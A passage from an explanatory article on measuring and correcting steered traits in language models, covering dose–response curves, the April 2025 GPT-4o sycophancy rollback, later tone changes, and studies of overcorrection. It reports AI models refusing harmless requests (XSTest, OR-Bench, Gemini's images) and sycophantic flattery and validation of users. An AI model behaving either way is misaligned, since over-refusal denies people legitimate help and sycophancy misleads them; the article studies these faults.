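Losses like this can seem to start at a threshold. Faithfulness hardly changed up to a strength of 1, and Anthropic's knowledge scores held up until the steering factor passed 5. A smooth curve can produce the same appearance. Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the directions that the developer didn't mean to steer:

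collateral damage = average of (f · (new activation − old activation))²

Here f is one of those directions, and the dot product gives the size of the change along it. When steering adds αv, each change grows in proportion to α, so the damage grows with α². Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the same quadratic growth for the rise in cross-entropy under weak steering. At low strengths, the damage may be too small to notice. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure of damage rose, with correlations below −0.9.

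Reducing the steering strength therefore shrinks some side effects more than others. Halving the strength should cut damage that grows with its square to a quarter, but should only halve the shift in an entangled trait such as agreement. Because behaviour often follows an S-curve, a steady change inside the model can still produce a sudden change in its answers.

### Does removing the overlap remove the side effects?

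If the steering vector is (2, 0.63) and agreement lies along (0, 1), a developer can subtract the part that points towards agreement and steer with (2, 0). This removes no warmth if the overlap came from badly matched examples, but it removes some if the model's own direction for warmth overlaps with agreement. If the cosine between those two directions is c, a share of 1 − c² of the original movement along the warmth direction remains.

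| Cosine between the directions | Movement left after removing the overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.46 | 79% |
| 0.87 | 24% |

At a cosine of 0.87, the developer would need about four times the dose to move the trait as far as before, and the larger dose could cause new damage in other directions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) similarly reports that making the vectors for different personality traits strictly perpendicular reduced their dependence on one another but substantially weakened the steering.

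In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) built vectors for the Big Five traits in Llama-3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and tried corrections ranging from none to full removal of the overlap between vectors. Ong and colleagues note that even making the vectors perpendicular did not eliminate the interference between traits.

One reason is that the subtraction happens at a single layer. If a later layer associates warmth with agreement, it can turn extra warmth into extra agreement even when the original vector contained none. Another reason is that the vector is partly arbitrary. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a random perpendicular direction to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment barely changed their effects. Very different vectors can therefore steer a trait equally well,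 so the angle between two traits' vectors may be a poor guide to how the traits interact.

Ong and colleagues tried to account for the later layers. Using only unsteered text, they learned how activations at the steering layer relate to those four or five layers later, and which later activations go with each behaviour. They then calculated how a steering vector would change the later activations and which behaviours it would raise or lower. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It couldn't predict the size of the changes, so a developer could use it to decide which behaviours to test but would still have to test them.

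## Do corrections swing too far the other way?

When users complain that a model shows too much of a trait, the developer usually trains or prompts it in the opposite direction. That correction is also steering, so it can overshoot too. For example, a model that used to agree with everything has swung too far if it now rejects claims it has good reason to accept. New complaints alone don't prove that a correction went too far, because people used to one style may dislike any change, even one that brings the model closer to its target.

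### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post that Fortune quoted.

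OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose the primary reward scores agreeing answers 0.5 lower than correcting ones, and two new signals each score them 0.3 higher. Adding one signal still leaves agreeing answers 0.2 lower overall, but adding both puts them 0.1 higher, so training starts to favour them. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, so we can't check whether this happened.

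Before the launch, automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, it could see the problem. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

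Sycophancy already violated OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of intended behaviour, so the excess was real and not just a change in what users expected. The rollback couldn't overcorrect, because it returned the model to a known earlier state. It may even have corrected too little, since Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates and OpenAI reverted only the latest.

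### Was GPT-5 too cold?

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and users soon complained that it felt cold. Nick Turley, an OpenAI vice president, described the first version as "just very to the point", according to Dataconomy. On 15 August, OpenAI announced a warmer version that would use more phrases like "Good question". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

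OpenAI has adjusted ChatGPT's tone many times since. The sources for the changes below are its release notes, two of its announcements (*GPT‑5.1* (2025) and *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026)) and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer and more conversational |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts to the context |
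| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More personal, with fewer emoji, then fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More direct, and readier to correct the user |

The February change came 19 days after the January one and could be a correction of it, but this is hard to confirm because "conversational" and "measured" aren't opposite ends of one scale, and OpenAI published no scores for either. A swing in emoji use would be easier to show, because anyone can count emoji. OpenAI made GPT-4o "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji in January 2025, and early testers of the March 2025 version noticed fewer. The reduction in May 2026 suggests emoji had become too common again, although nobody has published counts.

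TechRadar reports that users initially found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic. Warmth and agreement are separate traits, so a model can sound cold and still endorse a false belief. The complaints therefore don't show that OpenAI had overcorrected sycophancy.

Expectations played a part. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) describes users who had become strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and "openly rebelled" when it changed. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a few months to pacify them. Turley's remark suggests that the tone had also changed, but without a stated target for warmth, we can't tell whether GPT-5 fell below it. OpenAI now offers presets such as "Friendly" and "Efficient" because preferences differ between people and even between conversations.

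Anthropic has described something close to an overcorrection in Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test, it had its models continue real conversations in which an older Claude model might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37 per cent of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Opus 4.5 in 10 per cent. Anthropic attributes Haiku's result to training that emphasised pushback, which testing showed "can sometimes feel excessive to the user", and it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

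Sycophancy didn't return to its earlier level when Anthropic relaxed the correction. In simulated conversations, all three models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. The right score on the first test is also unclear. Anthropic didn't select conversations where the older model had answered badly, so some may not have needed a change of course. Anthropic later halved the sycophancy rate in relationship advice between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with improvements in other areas. But a sycophancy rate doesn't measure whether a model still agrees with users who are right.

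### Do models start rejecting correct claims?

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They took 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly and added a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer. After being fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users, Llama 2 accepted the suggestion only 35.2 per cent of the time, Mistral 27.4 per cent and Qwen2.5 46.7 per cent. When the researchers instead prompted the models to reason step by step, the rates were 75.2, 60.9 and 73.3 per cent.

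The difference may overstate the harm, because Beigi and colleagues don't give acceptance rates for the untreated models, and they suggest that step-by-step reasoning can itself make a model more receptive to what the user says. Fine-tuning probably left the models too dismissive of true claims, but they were also still too trusting of false ones. When a question contained a false claim, the fine-tuned models answered truthfully only 20 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with 48 to 57 per cent for the original models without misleading input.

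A model can reasonably reject some correct suggestions from users. Suppose a question has four options and users pick the right one 70 per cent of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the other three. Before seeing the user's answer, a model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the option the user will pick 30 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the user's suggestion should raise the probability of that option to 75 per cent, so the model should switch. If the model had started at 95 and 3 per cent, it should keep its own answer, even though the user will sometimes be right.

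The target is clearer when the user supplies evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models in two situations. In one, the model had answered correctly and the user pushed a wrong answer without evidence. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and received a reference note supporting the right answer. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies, either only to resist pressure or to resist pressure and accept evidence.

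The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as changes in percentage points. Lower is better for giving in to pressure, and higher is better for accepting evidence.

| Questions | Resistance training: gives in | Resistance training: accepts evidence | Training on both: gives in | Training on both: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
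| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Resistance training caused a large overcorrection on fact-checking and a smaller one on maths, but on obscure facts it improved both resistance and responsiveness to evidence. Training on both kinds of example prevented the loss of responsiveness, although the model then gave in more often on maths. Training on both improved the two behaviours together in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

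A correction can also make the original fault worse instead of producing the opposite one. Qwen3-8B gave in to pressure only 17.1 per cent of the time before training, and training it to resist made it give in more often on all four sets of questions.

### The same trade-off in newer models

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added claims to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models adopted them. Half the claims were false and followed a correct answer from the model, and half were true and followed an incorrect one. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of claims from users and 98 per cent of those from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21 and 27 per cent. Opus 5 was far less sycophantic, but it also disregarded the trustworthy source nearly three quarters of the time.

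This doesn't prove that Anthropic overcorrected Opus 5, because a model that is surer of its own answers will resist any claim that contradicts them. The researchers therefore also compared each model with and without system prompts against sycophancy. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they made the models less responsive to trustworthy sources as well as to the user. Among the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

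Giving in to users and accepting correction from a reliable source also depend partly on the same weights. The researchers found 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B that supported sycophancy and set them to zero, which cut the rate of giving in to users from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent. The model also corrected its mistakes less often when a reliable source pointed them out. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 39 per cent of the selected weights were the same. When they used plain factual recall instead, only 1 per cent were the same.

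Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy can also make a model answer fewer questions correctly. One that told Llama-3.1-8B to consider whether the user's claims were correct before agreeing cut how often it gave in from 57.4 to 21.8 per cent, but also lowered its MMLU score from 57.0 to 35.9. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports a milder side effect. Such prompts reduced errors that matched the user's false belief by up to 6.5 percentage points, but sometimes turned correct answers into expressions of uncertainty. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the trade-off also depends on how much a model can write before it answers.

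On questions without an agreed answer, a model can overcorrect by becoming contrarian. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a user's hint of yes or no to debate questions and calculated:

score = log₁₀(share of yes answers after a hint of yes ÷ share of yes answers after a hint of no)

The score is positive when the model follows the hint, negative when it goes against the hint, and zero, the target, when the hint makes no difference. Bhalla and Gligorić wrote a prompt with ten worked examples of considering the opposite view, which brought most models' scores close to zero. For confidently worded hints, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02.

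Claude Haiku 4.5 was already slightly contrarian, with an average of −0.06, and the same prompt moved that average to about −0.23. At that level, the model answers yes roughly 40 per cent less often after a hint toward yes than after a hint toward no. So a correction that works for a sycophantic model can push an already contrarian one further from the target.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. XSTest, a 2023 test by Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe prompts of this kind. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright with its default system prompt, and far fewer without it. In 2024 Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, a test with 80,000 prompts, and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse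 more harmless ones.

These refusals were a real fault in the models' behaviour, because the researchers chose the prompts in advance and judged them harmless. Changes in users' expectations can't affect the score, though people may disagree about borderline prompts.

More recent rates can be much lower, at least on one sensitive subject. Anthropic tested Claude on single messages about suicide and self-harm, including harmless ones about topics such as prevention research.

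| Model | Appropriate answers to clearly risky requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.075% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.075% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 handled risky requests better than Opus 4.1 and refused about one harmless request in 1,300. Haiku 4.5 did best on both risky and harmless requests, so greater caution with risky requests didn't require more refusals of harmless ones in these tests. Longer conversations were harder, but Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of them, up from 56 per cent for Opus 4.1. This score counts both refusing too much and revealing too much as failures, so we can't tell from it which error remains.

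Anthropic wrote these prompts itself and tested only one subject, so the rates aren't comparable with Llama 2's on XSTest. Refusals can still rise as a side effect of other training, as they did when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot, and about three weeks later it paused the tool's ability to make images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reports that the generator had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to show white people. The images went viral in the days before the pause (Fox Business, *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*).

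Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the product to avoid known problems with image generators, including violent images and pictures of real people. It also wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to return a range of people. But the tuning meant to produce this range "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as specific historical settings. The model also became "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some innocuous prompts.

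The main problem with the historical images was that the model applied the tuning to prompts where it didn't belong, although Raghavan says that the model overcompensated. Prompts for football players and Vikings have different targets. If Google had halved the strength of the tuning, some Vikings would probably still have been wrong, and more of the football pictures would have shown only one kind of person. The excessive refusals are a better example of overshoot, because Google wanted some caution and got more than it intended.

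Users' expectations can't explain either fault. Historical accuracy doesn't depend on what users are used to, and Google said it had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group. However, Google published no error rates, and the images that spread online were the most striking ones, so they show that the faults existed but not how common they were.

### Is this delayed feedback?

Delay can make a controller overshoot, as with the slow shower, and a developer has the same problem if it finishes the next release before it hears complaints about the last one. Suppose a trait is 4 points above its target in two successive releases, and the developer then corrects a fraction k of the error from one release earlier:

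next error = current error − k × previous error

| k | Release 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Correcting the whole reported error makes the trait swing indefinitely between 4 points too high and 4 points too low. If each correction covers only half the error (k = 0.5), the swings die away, and at a quarter (k = 0.25) the trait never crosses the target. Without the delay, a full correction would reach the target in one step.

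The GPT-4o episode doesn't fit this model well. OpenAI noticed the problem within days and restored an old version, whereas the controller in the example can only push in the opposite direction. Slow feedback wasn't the main cause either. OpenAI had thumbs-up ratings and user trials before the launch, but they favoured the sycophantic version, and collecting this biased feedback more often wouldn't have made it accurate.

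The later changes of tone look more like a feedback loop, since OpenAI released models, heard complaints and adjusted the models. But this loop has no single target, because ChatGPT's users want different levels of warmth. Any level will draw complaints from some of them, and a developer who follows the louder group could keep changing the model without getting closer to what users as a whole want. Users' preferences can also shift as they get used to a model.

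A new release can also respond differently to the same correction, so a developer can't assume k stays the same. To find a true oscillation, someone would have to score successive versions on the same prompts with the same judge. OpenAI's release notes describe the changes only in words such as "warmer" and "more measured".

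## How can a dose–response curve for steering be measured?

A dose–response curve shows how far each strength of an intervention moves a trait, instead of describing the change with words such as "warmer". To measure one, a researcher applies the intervention at several strengths, scores the trait at each and fits a curve to the scores, as pharmacologists do when they test a drug.

### The logistic curve

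Pharmacologists often fit a four-parameter logistic curve:

response = baseline + (maximum − baseline) ÷ (1 + (EC50 ÷ dose)^slope)

The baseline is the response at zero dose, and the maximum is the level the response approaches at very high doses. The EC50 is the dose at which the response is halfway between the two. The slope describes how sharply the response rises around the EC50.

Suppose warmth is scored from 0 to 100, and the curve for a warmth steering vector has a baseline of 10, a maximum of 90, an EC50 of 4 and a slope of 3. A dose of 4 gives a score of 10 + 80 ÷ 2 = 50. At a dose of 5, (4 ÷ 5)³ is 0.512, so the score is 10 + 80 ÷ 1.512, or about 63. This 25% increase in dose adds about 13 points, while a 25% increase from 8 to 10 adds only about 4 because the curve is already close to its maximum.

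Solving the formula for the dose gives the setting for any target between the baseline and the maximum:

dose = EC50 × ((target − baseline) ÷ (maximum − target))^(1 ÷ slope)

For a target of 60, the dose is 4 × (50 ÷ 30)^(1/3), or about 4.7.

Suppose the developer moves the model to a new setting, where the EC50 falls from 4 to 2.48, or 62 per cent of its old value, and the other three parameters stay the same. A dose of 4, which used to give 50, now gives about 75. A dose of 4.7, which used to hit the target of 60, now gives 80, an overshoot of 20 points, although the developer has not changed the steering. Multiplying the old doses by 0.62 would correct both errors. In pharmacological terms, the steering is more potent, because it needs a smaller dose for the same effect, but its efficacy is unchanged, because its maximum effect is the same.

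The theory of steering strength predicts a similar S-shape for the words linked to a trait. But measured traits sometimes fall as the dose rises further, which a logistic curve can't capture. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three shapes among five traits. Autonomy and deference rose with the dose until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate doses, then settled into a different behaviour at high ones. Steering for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, and no dose replaced it with another action. An EC50 makes sense only for autonomy and deference, and only if the fit excludes doses past the collapse.

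Some researchers don't use the logistic formula. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) marks the three doses at which the behaviour flips, steering works best and the output collapses. Jin and colleagues assume only that the curve never falls. They measure the average trait score at a grid of strengths and use isotonic regression, which smooths out any dip by averaging neighbouring points into a flat step. They join the points with straight lines and pick the smallest strength that reaches the target. If a target lies outside the fitted range, they mark it as unreachable before testing. Their approach is safer for hitting a target, but a logistic curve gives an EC50 that researchers can compare between settings.

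### Does a dose that works in chat work in an agent?

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, measured how steering changes when a model moves from chat to working as an agent, which plans, calls tools and reads the results before it answers. Pinto built a refusal vector from a model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests that it would normally answer. Each request appeared word for word both as a plain chat message and in an agent format, in which the model writes down a thought, calls a dummy tool and receives a fixed result.

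The first version of the paper, from July 2026, compared the settings at one dose per model:

transfer ratio = change in refusal rate in the agent ÷ change in refusal rate in chat

For Qwen2.5-7B at a dose of 24, the ratio was at least 3.68. This is a lower bound because the agent already refused almost everything and could hardly refuse more. For Llama-3.1-8B at a dose of 4, the ratio was 0.06. From these ratios alone, steering would seem far stronger in Qwen agents than in chat and nearly useless in Llama agents.

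The warmth example shows why a ratio at one dose can mislead. Its two settings differ only in EC50, which falls from 4 to 2.48.

| Dose | Warmth, old setting | Warmth, new setting | Ratio of the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 37.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 74.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 1.1 |

Testing only dose 1 would show a fourfold increase, while testing only dose 8 would show almost no change. Two ratios can also agree when the curves have moved in opposite directions, because the ratio is near 1 whenever the response is close to its maximum in both conditions. Pinto checked for this by comparing Llama's ratios with those of models whose EC50 had moved the other way. The intervals around the two ratios overlapped in 9 of 80 comparisons.

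The current version of the paper therefore measures whole curves, with 200 requests per condition, and reports how far the EC50 shifts. In Gemma-3-12B, the EC50 for inducing refusals in the agent was 62 per cent of its value in chat, the figure used in the warmth example. From chat to agent, it fell by 12.4 units in Qwen2.5-7B (interval 10.9 to 13.7), showed no clear change in Qwen2.5-3B, and rose by between 0.8 and 1.3 units in Llama-3.1-8B. A unit of dose means something different in each model, so percentages are better than units for comparing models.

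The shift could explain Llama's ratio of 0.06. If the curve is steep, a small rise in the EC50 can remove most of the effect at one particular dose, and a slightly higher dose may restore it. Pinto also tested whether the change between settings was better explained by moving the curve along the dose axis or by rescaling its height. Moving it fitted better in all three refusal-inducing cases compared. But the doses needed for a quarter and for three quarters of the effect moved by different numbers of units, so a developer can't simply add the EC50 shift to every dose.

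The agent format does not seem to weaken the vector itself. In the July measurements, the vector's strength in the later layers of the agent was 97.5 per cent of its strength in chat for Qwen2.5-7B and 116 per cent for Llama. The format therefore appears to change how the model's behaviour responds to the vector, and the change may depend on the trait. At the one dose tested, a sycophancy vector had 78 per cent of its chat effect in the Qwen agent, with an interval from 55 to 106 per cent, so the effect may not have changed. The additive formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which context changes only the starting level, was compatible with the sycophancy result, but its prediction for induced refusals was off by 67 points.

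Pinto displays one curve but draws no general conclusion from it, because the fit included a dose at which almost no answers were coherent. The curve was for OLMo-2-7B, and it suggested that this was a second model whose EC50 for induced refusals was higher in the agent than in chat. At a dose of 43, none of the model's 200 chat answers was coherent, and only 2 of the agent's answers were. The software dropped that dose from the chat curve but kept it in the agent curve. It couldn't calculate the uncertainty of a point based on two answers, so it used the smallest value it allowed, which gave the least reliable point the most weight.

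The other results also need replication. They come from a single author, Pinto, who chose the questions and decided what to claim, while an autonomous AI research loop designed the tests, ran them and scored the outcomes. Several of Pinto's preregistered predictions failed, including a forecast of the EC50 shift from measurements made before the model generated any text. That forecast failed on the first new model family used to test it.

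The direction of the shifts is better supported than their size. The logistic formula fit best in only one of five cases, and the estimated shift varied by up to a factor of three between formulas. Llama's rise no longer differs clearly from zero if the fit leaves out the highest doses, where the two settings converge. Unlike the agent prompt, the chat prompt included an instruction to comply. This could make refusals harder to induce in chat and so exaggerate a fall in the agent's EC50, though an earlier test on one model showed no clear effect.

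### Why the right dose on average is wrong for some prompts

Each of these curves averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look very different. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a trait or attitude. At each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the trait. They then fitted a straight line to the seven results and used its slope as the measure of steering's effect.

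This slope varied widely from one question to the next. In several sets it was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that more steering made the intended answer less likely. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", which had nothing to do with the trait. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they built the vectors.

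In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for the cause in 36 such sets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Each steering vector was the average of 250 differences between paired activations. When the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and fewer questions moved the wrong way. When they were scattered, their average was a poor guide to any one question. Rewording the training prompts in seven ways produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so better wording is unlikely to solve the problem.

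Braun also suggests that the strength a model needs may differ between prompts, as the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts. Suppose half of a developer's prompts have an EC50 of 2 and the other half an EC50 of 6, with the same baseline, maximum and slope as before. A dose of 3.5 gives an average warmth of almost exactly 50, but about 77 on the first half and 23 on the second, so no answer is near a target of 50. The averaged curve is also flatter than either half's curve, so a developer who saw only the average would expect a small increase in dose to be safer than it is.

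When steering moves some prompts the wrong way, the others must go further past the target for the average to reach it. If a quarter of prompts lose 10 points of warmth and the developer raises the dose until the average gain is 20, the remaining prompts must gain an average of 30.

The tests by Tan and colleagues and by Braun used older models and measured a choice between two answers, not the tone of written text. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, found differences between prompts in generated answers too. They added refusal vectors to two models at every whole-number dose up to 8 and, for each harmless request, recorded the lowest dose that made the model refuse. The table gives the median of these doses for vectors built from their whole pool of examples.

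| Harmless requests | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench (requests that look harmful) | 1 | 2 |
| XSTest (requests that look harmful) | 3 | 4 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5 | 6 |

A dose chosen by testing ordinary instructions would therefore be several times what a typical OR-Bench request needs. A developer who wanted a little more caution could calibrate the dose on everyday chats and end up with a model that refuses many sensitive but harmless questions.

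Bodin and colleagues' paper is a useful model because it reports more than the best result at the best dose. It gives the median lowest dose, the share of requests that the vector flipped, and the share of prompts whose answers degenerated at some dose. Readers can use these figures to identify a bad vector. With Llama, the vector from the whole pool flipped 94 per cent of the Alpaca requests, and answers to 3 per cent of prompts across all their tests degenerated. A vector from a poorly chosen subset flipped only 27 per cent, and answers to 41 per cent of prompts degenerated.

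A full curve would give the share of requests refused and the share of outputs that degenerated at each dose. These figures don't, because a request counts as flipped if any dose works. The 94 per cent may therefore be higher than the refusal rate at any single dose.

### A protocol for measuring the curve

These studies suggest the following steps for a developer who wants to raise a model's warmth to 60.

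1. State the target before measuring anything, including a tolerance and the prompts it applies to. "An average of 60, with at least 80 per cent of answers between 50 and 70" is a target that a test can fail. An average alone could hide the split between answers at 77 and answers at 23.

2. Run a cheap pilot to find where the trait starts to rise, then choose at least five doses that cover at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the EC50. This is Pinto's rule. For the curve in the warmth example, doses of 1.5, 2.5, 4, 6 and 10 would give levels of about 14, 26, 50, 72 and 85. Ordinary experiments rarely meet this standard. Pinto checked all 349,843 outputs behind the July version and found 25 combinations of model, behaviour and layer with several doses in both settings, of which only one met the rule. In one near miss, the whole change took place between two neighbouring doses,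 so an extra dose anywhere else would have added nothing.

3. At every dose, repeat the test with at least five random vectors of the same length. If they also raise the warmth score, part of the effect comes from disturbing the model or from the judge. Other methods need their own controls. For fine-tuning, one option is to train on the same conversations in a neutral style, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their cold models. The developer should also confirm that the comparison really decides which results count. Pinto had planned to admit a model only if the real vector beat the random ones, but an audit showed that this part of the check had never run.

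4. Score coherence, accuracy, agreement and any other trait that matters on the same answers, and draw a curve for each. Incoherent answers belong in the results as an outcome of their own. If the developer discards them, the average at a high dose describes only the answers that survived. The list should include changes that a warmth score would miss. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, strong steering towards an emotion made Qwen2.5 models produce Chinese text.

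5. Check the judge against people who don't know which dose produced each answer, using a sample from every dose. Pinto's July scorer agreed with human labels on 83.8 per cent of 100 answers. Overall agreement isn't enough, because an error that depends on length can move the curve for long answers more than the curve for short ones and look like a real shift in the EC50. When Pinto applied the same length-related correction in both settings, the direction of the shift stayed the same in all five cases.

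6. Put a confidence interval around each point and around the chosen dose. One way is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. After thousands of rounds (Pinto used 10,000), the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Each draw should keep all of a prompt's answers together, because the same prompt tends to score high or low at every dose. This interval covers only the choice of prompts. The standard errors in *Genesis Steering*, for example, leave out errors by the judge and random variation in the model's answers, so a developer should also repeat the test with fresh answers and a second judge.

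7. Test the chosen dose on new prompts in the setting where people will use the model, and measure the curve again after any change to the model, the vector or the prompt format. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that RLHF made Gemma-2 models 1.21 times as sensitive to steering and Llama-3.2 models 1.33 times as sensitive, but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5.

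### What is the dose of a prompt, a reward or fine-tuning?

In activation steering, the multiplier α is only part of the dose, because steering vectors differ in length. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, the deference vector was 2.7 times as long as the autonomy vector. At α = 3, the autonomy vector still worked, while the deference vector made the output collapse. Multiplying α by the vector's length makes doses easier to compare, but the paper concludes that coherence also depends on the vector's direction.

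Prompt wordings such as "slightly warm" and "warm" can usually be put in order, but the distance between them is undefined. A researcher can still plot the trait at each wording and pick the wording whose result is closest to the target. An EC50 would be meaningless, because it would depend on the numbers the researcher assigned to the wordings. Counting the statements or examples in the prompt gives a numerical axis, though two statements are not necessarily twice the dose of one.

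For reward training, the dose can be β or the distance the model moves from its base policy. Distance is easier to compare between runs with different rewards. Saving the model at several points during one run gives a curve with little extra compute, but the points are not independent, and a run with a different β may reach the same distance by a different path. If the reward always rises with warmth, warmth has no maximum in the idealised model and the curve has no EC50, but the developer can still find the dose that brings warmth to 60.

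In fine-tuning, the dose can be defined in several ways. The number of epochs is the simplest, but an epoch at a high learning rate changes the model more than one at a low rate. A curve over epochs can also flatten early, as warmth did after two epochs in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. Varying the share of training examples that show the trait, or how strongly they show it, is more useful to someone preparing a data set, but each point on the curve requires its own training run. Researchers can also train once and then scale the weight change up or down, as Xu and colleagues did, which gives a continuous dose much like α.

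These dose axes have no common unit, so an EC50 of 4 for a steering vector and an EC50 of one epoch for fine-tuning don't show which method is stronger. But all four methods can share a response axis if the researcher uses the same prompts and the same judge. A fair comparison then uses doses that produce the same level of the trait.

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compares, on one scale, the effects of prompts meant to evoke gratitude or a lack of control with those of activation steering at doses labelled from "Low" to "Extreme". For gratitude, the Low dose had less effect than the prompt, and the Extreme dose had more. For lack of control, even the Low dose had more effect than the prompt. If the prompt's effect is the target, the Low dose therefore undershoots for gratitude and overshoots for lack of control. At the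 Extreme dose, the scoring software could still read only 72 and 77 per cent of the outputs, so the averages there leave out about a quarter of the answers.

The researcher can compare side effects at matching trait levels by plotting them against the trait instead of the dose. Suppose a prompt and a fine-tuned model both reach a warmth of 60, but the prompt raises the factual error rate by 2 percentage points and fine-tuning raises it by 6. The prompt is then the better choice for that target. The result may differ at a target of 80, which the prompt may be unable to reach.

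## Which methods hold a trait at its target?

A developer who can score a trait can reward the model for scoring close to the target instead of for showing more of the trait. This is the most direct remedy for both overshoot and undershoot. Other remedies limit side effects, but most of them weaken the intended change, reduce quality or require extra computing.

### Rewarding closeness to the target

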